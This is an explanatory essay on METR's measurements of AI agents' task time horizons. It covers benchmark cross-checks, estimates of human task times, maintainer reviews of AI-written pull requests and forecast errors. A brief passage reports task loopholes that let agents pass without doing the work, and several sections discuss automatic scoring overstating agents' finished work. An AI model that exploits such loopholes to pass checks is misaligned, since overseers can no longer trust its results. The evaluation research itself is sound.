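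The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later fixed by the maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The edited code then has to pass every automated test in a set that the agent never sees. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

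Many of the problems were unfair because the report was too vague to act on or the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 problems, three developers to each, and discarded every problem that any of the three considered seriously flawed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), this removed 68% of them. OpenAI then picked 500 of the remaining problems, keeping as many as possible of those that take longer to solve, and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

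The developers also estimated how long each fix would take, choosing from four ranges, and these estimates make the benchmark suitable for METR's method. Other measures of a task's size don't always work as substitutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports no significant relation between o1's success and a job's price on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices.

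SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow kind of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Most of the fixes are small, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the time METR assigned to each range and the average time METR's contractors took on the few tasks they tried.

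| Developers' estimate | Tasks | Average lines of code changed | Time METR assigned | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 | 30 minutes | not timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes (2 tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported | 480 minutes | not timed |

### From time ranges to horizons

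For this check, Kwa and colleagues used published task-by-task results from the official SWE-bench repository for six of the 11 models in their March 2025 fit, instead of running agents themselves. The oldest was the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and the newest was o1, from December 2024.

The method needs one time for each task, so "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" replaces each range with the geometric mean of its two ends. The range from 15 minutes to an hour becomes √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes, and the range from one to four hours becomes 120 minutes. The range above four hours has no upper end, so the paper sets one at 16 hours, which gives 480 minutes and affects only three tasks. The range under 15 minutes has no stated lower end, but the 3.9 minutes assigned to it implies a lower end of one minute, since √(1 × 15) is about 3.9. This choice matters more because the range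 contains 196 tasks, and a lower end of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes and a less steep trend.

The researchers treated each software project as a task family and weighted each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its project, as they had done with HCAST. If Django supplied 225 of the 500 tasks, for example, those tasks would together count as 15. The researchers then fitted the same kind of logistic curve to each model's results.

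The resulting horizons are the same in both versions of the paper:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.56 minutes | 1.18 minutes | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 minutes | 0.83 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 minutes | 5.96 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.22 minutes | 5.91 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 28.98 minutes | 16.88 minutes | 1.7 |
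| o1 | 39.21 minutes | 51.21 minutes | 0.8 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have horizons of about a minute on SWE-bench Verified, but its shortest tasks have an assigned time of 3.9 minutes. Both models failed most of even these tasks, so their horizons come from extending the fitted curve below 3.9 minutes.

### How large the gap is

The first and last models, which OpenAI released 395 days apart, are enough to check the 70-day figure by hand. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon rose from 1.18 to 51.21 minutes, which is 5.4 doublings, or one every 73 days. On METR's own tasks, it rose from 8.56 to 39.21 minutes, which is 2.2 doublings, or one every 180 days.

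The published line through six models' horizons on SWE-bench Verified has a doubling time of 70 days. Kwa and colleagues compare this with the doubling time of the 2024 models on METR's tasks, which is 104 days in the March 2025 version and 143 days in the current one. Neither comparison is quite like for like, because the SWE-bench Verified series starts with a 2023 model. A line through the same six models' horizons on METR's tasks has a doubling time of about 155 days, so the horizon doubled a little more than twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified.

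The two horizons outside the benchmark's range, those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, do not explain this. Without them, the doubling time is still 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and falls to about 113 days on METR's tasks.

Six models are too few to measure either rate precisely. Judging only by the scatter around each line, the 95% interval is about 45 to 150 days for SWE-bench Verified and about 90 to 490 days for METR's tasks. These intervals overlap, but because the same models appear in both series, comparing their ratios is more informative. The ratio falls from above 7 for the two oldest models to below 1 for the newest. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a trend that strong only about 2% of the time, so the gap between the two rates probably has another cause.

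### Why underrated easy tasks make the line steeper

METR's explanation is that the developers' estimates are too short for the easiest tasks. According to Kwa and colleagues, the developers estimated times for someone who had already spent a few hours learning the project's code. METR's contractors had not done this, so their times include learning how the code works.

In their announcement of the study, Kwa and colleagues pointed out that leaving out this preparation matters most for short tasks, where it would have been a large part of the total. If preparation took 29 minutes for every fix, a four-minute fix would take 33 minutes, about eight times as long as the estimate, while a two-hour fix would take about two and a half hours, only a quarter longer.

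Suppose one model passes half the tasks in the range under 15 minutes, and another, released a year later, passes half the tasks in the range from one to four hours. Using the times that METR assigned from the developers' estimates, the horizon rises from 3.9 minutes to 120, which is almost five doublings, or one every 74 days. Using the contractors' times, the horizon for the same two models rises from 32.9 minutes to 131.6, which is two doublings, or one every 183 days. Underestimating how long the easy tasks take makes the early model's horizon too short but hardly changes the later one's, so the calculated doubling time is too short.

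In this example, each doubling in the developers' time corresponds to only about 0.4 of a doubling in the contractors' time. If the same relation held at every task length, the 70-day doubling time would become about 170 days, close to the 155 days for the same six models on METR's tasks. METR's explanation could therefore account for the whole gap.

But the correction would make all six models' horizons two to four times as long on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's tasks. Converted into contractors' time by the same rule, Claude 3 Opus would have a horizon of about 18 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and o1 about 93 minutes. If the contractors' times are right, the models were considerably better at SWE-bench Verified than at METR's tasks that take people equally long. That could well be true, since the benchmark consists of clearly described bugs in famous projects whose code the models had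 probably seen in training.

The 70-day figure may also be right for the kind of horizon it measures. A horizon based on developers who already know the code is valid, and it could have grown faster than one based on newcomers. METR bases its horizon on newcomers, so the two rates measure different things.

### How much seven baselines can settle

There is little evidence that the time estimates for the easy tasks are too low. Kwa and colleagues collected seven baselines on six of the 500 tasks, and the paper gives results for only six of the baselines. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one estimate was right. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours, which fits the estimates. Brand and Denain consider the sample too small for strong conclusions.

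The four short tasks have a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, but their times differ by a factor of ten. If the logarithms of such times form a bell curve, as they usually do, the 95% interval for the true average runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. Even the lower end is above the 3.9 minutes that METR assigned, which supports the claim that contractors need longer. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the size of the correction depends on it. The same calculation gives a corrected doubling time of about 93 days if the average is 10 minutes and about 300 days if it is an hour.

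METR did not time any tasks from the range between 15 minutes and an hour, which makes up more than half the benchmark. The contractors' average for the easiest tasks is longer than the 30 minutes METR assigned to this middle range. Unless the four tasks took unusually long, the developers probably underestimated the times for the middle range too, by an unknown amount. Timing 20 or 30 tasks from each of the two shorter ranges would be modest work compared with the baselining for HCAST, and would largely settle the question.

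### Other reasons the rate may be too fast

The published results also differ in their scaffolds. METR used a similar basic scaffold for most models on its own tasks, but the teams that submit results to SWE-bench choose their own. If newer models had better scaffolds, progress would look faster than the models alone could explain. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. If success falls with task length about as steeply as on METR's tasks, that difference corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, from about three minutes to about six. If a weaker scaffold had halved the measured horizon of the November 2023 GPT-4, correcting for it would lengthen the doubling time between the first and last models from 73 days to 89.

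In its July 2025 follow-up, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For that benchmark it used Epoch AI's results, which come from a standardised procedure but don't include o1 or o3. Horizons on benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. The 70-day doubling time for SWE-bench Verified is near the fast end of that range, so it isn't an extreme outlier.

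METR cautioned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models to do them. People may also tend to create benchmarks in areas where AI is about to improve quickly. Both concerns apply to SWE-bench, because it was a standard test of software engineering, a major target for AI companies in 2024. These concerns would make the 70-day rate a poor guide to programming in general even if every estimate of how long the tasks take humans were exact.

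### What the check adds to the seven-month estimate

The check is reasonable evidence that exponential growth isn't limited to METR's tasks. If the horizon on SWE-bench Verified had grown linearly between GPT-4 and o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had a horizon of about 30 minutes in June 2024. Exponential growth between the same two models predicts about 10 minutes, and the measured figure was 5.9. The data clearly curve upwards, but six models over 13 months are not enough to distinguish an exponential from other upward curves.

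The SWE-bench Verified check is not evidence for a seven-month doubling time. Its series includes no model from before November 2023, so it can't test the growth rate of the first four years, on which most of the long-run estimate depends. Over the 13 months it covers, the measured time horizon doubled much faster than every seven months, and METR's explanation for the difference relies on a handful of timed tasks.

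If METR had chosen tasks on which AI happened to improve unusually fast, we would expect slower growth on a benchmark that METR did not write. On SWE-bench Verified, measured growth was faster, or similar if the corrections are about right. This is some reassurance about METR's choice of tasks, but only for work that a program can score. Passing a benchmark's hidden tests is also a lower standard than writing a fix that a project's maintainers would accept.

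### Flawed tests and training on the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though the benchmark's developers had screened every task. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

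The faulty tests probably had little effect on METR's result. They mainly lower the scores of strong models, because weak models would have failed most of those tasks anyway. If anything, they made o1's horizon too short and the measured growth too slow, so they can't explain the fast rate.

Memorised solutions could explain some of it, if newer models had memorised more of them. OpenAI did not test any of METR's six models for this, and its audit covered a period when the best scores were between 75% and 81%, far above those of 2023 and 2024. But earlier models could have memorised solutions too. When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen its tasks, and half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Nobody has measured whether o1 benefited more from memorisation than the November 2023 version of GPT-4 did.

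## Tests on messier tasks and real pull requests

Programs check the answers on SWE-bench Verified and in METR's own task suites, but few jobs are judged that way. If AI agents improve quickly at work a program can score and slowly at everything else, the seven-month figure could be correct for METR's tasks but a poor guide to programming jobs. Kwa and colleagues ran two small tests of this possibility, and METR returned to it in 2025 and 2026.

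### What jobs involve that the tasks leave out

Automatic scoring limits METR's tasks to problems with a checkable result, so agents rarely have to judge what a good result would look like. Kwa and colleagues list several other differences from real work. No task involves using a mouse or cooperating or competing with another autonomous agent. The environment changes only when the agent acts on it. Few tasks make the agent ration a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake heavily, partly because harsher tasks would have made the human baselines more expensive.

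The tasks also need little background knowledge, whereas someone who maintains a program can often guess the cause of a new bug from earlier ones and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

These differences probably make real work harder for agents, which would shorten their time horizons. The differences would change the doubling time only if the gap between METR's tasks and real work were growing or shrinking.

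### The messiness test

To look for such a change, Kwa and colleagues defined 16 features that they expected to be more common in real work and to affect AI agents' performance. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for the presence or absence of every feature. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. Five of the 16 were:

| Feature | When a task has it |
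|---|---|
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |
| No way to check | The agent gets no means of testing its answer along the way |
| Unclear scoring | The agent doesn't know exactly what counts, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to work with others, or run several processes at once |
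| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The tasks had low messiness scores, with a mean of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier HCAST tasks than expected from the tasks' length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. For an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task and a success curve with a slope β of 1, an 8-percentage-point drop is equivalent to making the task about 40% longer, or roughly half a doubling.

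The trend, however, looked much the same for messier and cleaner tasks. In both groups, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The March 2025 version of the paper also gives May 2025 as the end date, so that date probably marks the edge of a chart, not a measurement. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

This is encouraging for the seven-month estimate, but the test could detect only a large difference, because equal gains in percentage points aren't necessarily equal gains in horizon. With a β of 1, going from 30% to 70% success takes about 2.4 doublings, while going from 10% to 50% takes about 3.2. Depending on where each group started, the two doubling times could differ by perhaps a third. The test also covers only models from 2023 onwards, because the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 stand-ins scored zero on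 the messier tasks.

The larger problem is that the test covers a narrow range of messiness, from tidy tasks to slightly less tidy ones. None of them is as messy as writing a research paper.

Kwa and colleagues chose features that seemed to matter for current models, and they expected every one to make tasks harder. They caution that the score may therefore exaggerate how much messiness hurts performance, and that adjustments based on it may work poorly for much older or newer models. Because the features were weaknesses of the newest models, this bias should have made progress on the messier tasks look slower, so it doesn't explain the similar trends.

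A smaller experiment in the March 2025 version shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. Kwa and colleagues took an HCAST task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. The human time for the task rose from 24 to 53 minutes. Given o1's 39-minute horizon and a β of 1, its success rate should have fallen from 62% to 42%, but its measured rate rose from 34% to 50%.

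The original question asked about the "AR report", but the document used the name "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. There were only about a hundred runs across both versions of the task, so the improvement could be chance, but the expected drop clearly didn't happen.

### Issues from METR's own code

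Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on real work that METR's staff had already done. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from the code for the time-horizon analysis. The models could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two separate pieces of work, so the researchers split it, making six tasks.

GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each task at least five times. The project's maintainers then scored each attempt as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. An attempt scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

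Issue 8 consists only of the title "Reweighting in bootstrapping" and one sentence, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." The bootstrap is the resampling procedure behind METR's confidence intervals. A maintainer would presumably know which weights the sentence refers to, where the code calculates them and why drawing a new sample changes them, but a newcomer has to work all of that out. A maintainer finished the task in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes. All 15 attempts by the AI agents scored zero.

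| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 minutes | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 minutes | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
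| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet no agent completed it in about 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and one asked "what is DVC?" (a program that manages data files). The agents knew the tools but had trouble working within a larger body of code.

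Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted but much worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The table below supports this. It shows each model's predicted success on the four tasks with both contractor and maintainer times, based on the model's horizon on METR's tasks and a β of 1.

| Model | Prediction from maintainers' times | Prediction from contractors' times | Actual average score |
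|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The match is rough because the scores include partial credit and there are only four tasks. But using the maintainers' times overestimates every model's performance by a wide margin.

### Whose hour the horizon measures

If contractors need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon corresponds to about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work on their own code.

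Maintainers also have to review an agent's work. They took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt, so on a five-minute issue an agent would save them little time even if it always succeeded.

This is weak evidence about the slope, which would change only if the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times depended on task length. In METR's four timed examples, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long on the five-minute issues and about six times as long on the 20-minute one. If that pattern were general, horizons in maintainers' time would have grown faster than METR's. Witkin's argument about specialists implies the reverse. Four issues are too few to settle the question, especially since the contractor on the longest one never produced a mergeable fix.

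The pull-request test also could not measure a trend directly, because OpenAI and Anthropic released the three models it covered between May and December 2024, a span of about one doubling at the seven-month rate.

### Passing the tests without finishing the job

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined how often a solution that passes automatic tests would also satisfy a person. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The issues came from an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

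An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the original developer's tests. It passed all of the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's standard curve for the model, with its 59-minute horizon, predicts 43%.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none could be merged as is. Four of the 15 passed the tests, but all four did not include adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original job took.

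No successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. On METR's curve with a β of 1, a rate that low would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon for mergeable work on these projects below 20 minutes.

In the earlier pull-request test, maintainers' times badly overestimated how well the models would do, but in this study they predicted the model's test results quite well. METR took this as substantial evidence that the core of these issues was no harder than HCAST tasks that take people about an hour. The projects are well documented, and their developers discuss the work in public, which may have given the agent more of the context it lacked on METR's own code. METR also selected issues that came with tests, and such issues tend to be clearly defined. In this study, the agent only had to pass the tests.

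METR thought the gap might grow because developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can verify, which may make models improve faster at verifiable work than at other work. But the agents were also making partial progress on documentation and code quality, and METR thought these skills might be improving at a similar pace even though they lagged behind.

### What maintainers would reject

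METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the best evidence on both the size of the gap and its trend. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers weren't told which pull requests came from AI.

They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

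Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Their scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. METR also calculated horizons under both standards:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
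| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference is about 2.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the seven-month rate. METR doesn't describe correcting these horizons for the human fixes that the maintainers rejected. If it made no correction, the horizons in the right-hand column would be somewhat too low.

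The trend is much less certain than the gap. Over the roughly 15 months between the first model and the last, the horizon doubled about every four months when scored by the tests and every seven or eight months when judged by the maintainers. METR warns against concluding from this that real progress was only half as fast. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months shorter under automatic scoring to two months longer. Several of the horizons based on maintainers' decisions are also near or below the 3.9 minutes assigned to the benchmark's easiest tasks, where the fitted curve has no data.

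The evidence from success rates is slightly clearer. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

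Counting only accepted solutions can also miss progress. Claude Opus 4's solutions were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of its rejected solutions worked and fell short only on code quality. METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit of the models, because the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, as human contributors usually can. Better instructions might remove many of the faults.

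Together, these studies make it quite likely that automatic scoring overstates how much finished work an agent can do by a factor of several. They don't show whether the overstatement is growing. If the true horizon had doubled one fewer time than the measured horizon in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its doubling time over that period would be about 290 days instead of 207. None of METR's tests is precise enough to rule that out.

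### Whether the trend extends beyond software

A common objection is that the trend describes only software. Kwa and colleagues largely accept this. They call the heavy skew towards software engineering and machine learning the most important limit on the variety of their tasks, and they expect horizons to differ in fields such as law, computational biology and research mathematics.

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of them, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet the same generation of AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A single time horizon would make no sense for both kinds of work.

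The evidence on growth is more favourable to METR. In its 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, horizons in mathematics and science grew at least as fast as in software. METR now reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A reader commenting at Transformer cited the 2025 comparison against sceptics such as Gary Marcus, who, as the reader recalled, had predicted that the trend would not extend beyond software. The reply was that METR's data should not change anyone's mind at all.

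That reply goes too far, since exponential growth on several unrelated benchmarks is some evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to software. But those benchmarks share the main weakness of METR's tasks, which is that they are scored automatically, so they don't measure how fast AI is improving at work that only a client, a colleague or a court can judge.

The objection therefore matters most for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues limit their projection of a one-month horizon to software tasks, but say that an AI with that horizon might be capable in many other areas, because AI performance has tended to improve across areas together. METR can't test that inference with its software data, and the gap between OSWorld and long-text search shows how uneven the improvement can be.

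## How later models compare with the estimate

The line METR fitted to past models is also a forecast, so models released after the study can show whether horizons on METR's kind of task kept growing at the same rate. They grew much faster, and by February 2026 the leading model's horizon was about four times the forecast. METR's tests on messier work can't settle whether AI improved more slowly outside its task suites.

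### The forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a 50% horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the central forecast for reaching that horizon is late 2029. In the current version, o3 raises the end of the line and the central forecast moves to mid-2029. The introduction gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, but a later section gives a different end date, so the range is approximate.

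The researchers use o1 to show which errors matter most. In December 2024, o1 had a 39-minute horizon. A month-long horizon, counted as 167 hours, is 257 times as long, or about eight doublings. The table shows when models would reach it under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|
| 39 minutes, doubling every 212 days | July 2029 |
| True horizon half as long | February 2030 |
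| True horizon twice as long | December 2028 |
| Doubling time twice as long | March 2034 |
| Doubling time half as long | April 2027 |

The forecast depends mainly on whether the growth rate holds. A twofold error in o1's horizon moves the date by one doubling, or seven months. A twofold error in the doubling time applies to all eight doublings, which makes the date more than two years earlier or more than four years later.

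### Predicted and measured horizons

A simple forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and doubles it every 212 days. The measured horizons below come from the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, except Claude Opus 4.6's, which METR reported in a note two months later.

| Model | Released | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
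| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 |

The ratio in the last column rises across later models, as it would if the growth rate were higher than forecast. If METR had only underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio would be about the same for every later model. Starting the forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also brings it closer to the later measurements, because that model was above the fitted line. A forecast from the line itself would give Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of only about two hours.

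Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). That is also about twice the forecast, so the larger suite doesn't explain the gap. Uncertainty about the original doubling time doesn't explain it either, because even the fastest rate in the March 2025 interval, one doubling every 171 days, would give Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of only about four hours.

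In the January 2026 note published by METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. At one doubling every seven months, they would have grown about 2.4-fold.

Growth at the 80% threshold was much closer to the forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and the March 2025 doubling time of 213 days would have raised it to about 36 minutes by November 2025. The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about the same as older models. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, compared with a forecast of about 46 minutes.

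The 50% horizons of both models were roughly ten times their 80% horizons, compared with four to six times in the original study. Either the newer models had become much better at long tasks without becoming as reliable on shorter ones, or METR's fitted curves were too flat. METR later found evidence that overly flat curves were at least part of the reason.

### METR's larger task suite

METR calls the new suite and its estimates Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR also switched from running the agents on Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

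Changing the software had little effect. When METR ran five models on the original tasks with both systems, two horizons rose and three fell. On the new tasks, three models' horizons differed by at most three minutes between the systems.

METR then refitted the trend for three periods. The "original tasks" column includes models up to Claude Opus 4.5, so its figures differ from those in the paper. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR reported them.

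| Models released | Original tasks | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR calculated the 196.5-day figure by combining the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models, so the figure is only partly a new measurement.

The estimate for models since 2023 changed most because the larger suite lowered the horizons of the early models and raised those of the recent ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the GPT-4 horizons makes the trend line since 2023 much steeper but hardly changes the slope of the line since 2019, because the GPT-4 models are near the middle of that line. The doubling time since 2023 is 20% shorter on the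 larger suite, which METR describes as 20% more rapid progress, but growth measured in doublings per year is about 26% faster.

On the larger suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, entirely below the original paper's interval of 171 to 249 days for 2019 to 2025. By the new figures, the horizon doubled 6.7 times in the four years from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4 and 6.5 times in the next two years and eight months.

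Seven months is out of date as the current doubling time. It is still roughly the average for 2019 to 2025, although METR's figure of 196 days is closer to six and a half months.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time had already fallen to about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an even faster rise, to an eight-hour horizon by that month, but GPT-5's horizon was first measured at 2 hours 17 minutes.

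### The March 2026 correction

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes METR's regularisation fix of 3 March 2026, but the 5.3-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.5 predates it. The fix cut recent horizons by at most 20%. A cut that large would lower Opus 4.5's figure to about 4.3 hours, still well above the forecast of 2.4 hours.

METR's note on the correction also examines other choices that affect the newest horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at the time, and so the one with the fewest tasks beyond its reach to hold the curve in place. These changes would lower its horizon from 12 hours:

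| Change to the analysis | Effect on Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use a different curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Leave out the public tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Rate no task at more than 8 hours | Falls by roughly 10% to 15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

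The first row is odd because better results on easy tasks shorten the model's 50% horizon. This happens because the logistic curve is sensitive to a few failures on very short tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. This is evidence that part of the tenfold gap between the two horizons comes from the fitting method.

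Errors in the human times affect the newest models most. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are likely to include many that are rated too long, because an overestimate can place a task in that group, and a model that passes those overrated tasks gets too much credit.

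None of these changes alone would bring Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon down to the forecast of 3.1 hours, which would take a cut of about three-quarters. Applying the 35%, 40% and 30% cuts in turn would leave about 3.3 hours, but probably counts some of the same error more than once. The choices also had less effect on most other models, several of which were already ahead of the forecast.

### How noisy the newest horizons are

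The main source of uncertainty is still the choice of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The central estimate was twice that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

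He is right about that jump, since a doubling in two months is well within the error of either measurement. The case against a seven-month doubling time is stronger because it doesn't depend on one model. Before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, the time horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each already about twice the forecast.

Each new model's measured horizon depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons during 2025. The post also notes that the topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Nobody has established that a company did this. If several companies trained heavily on those topics in 2025, measured growth that year would exceed the growth in general software skill.

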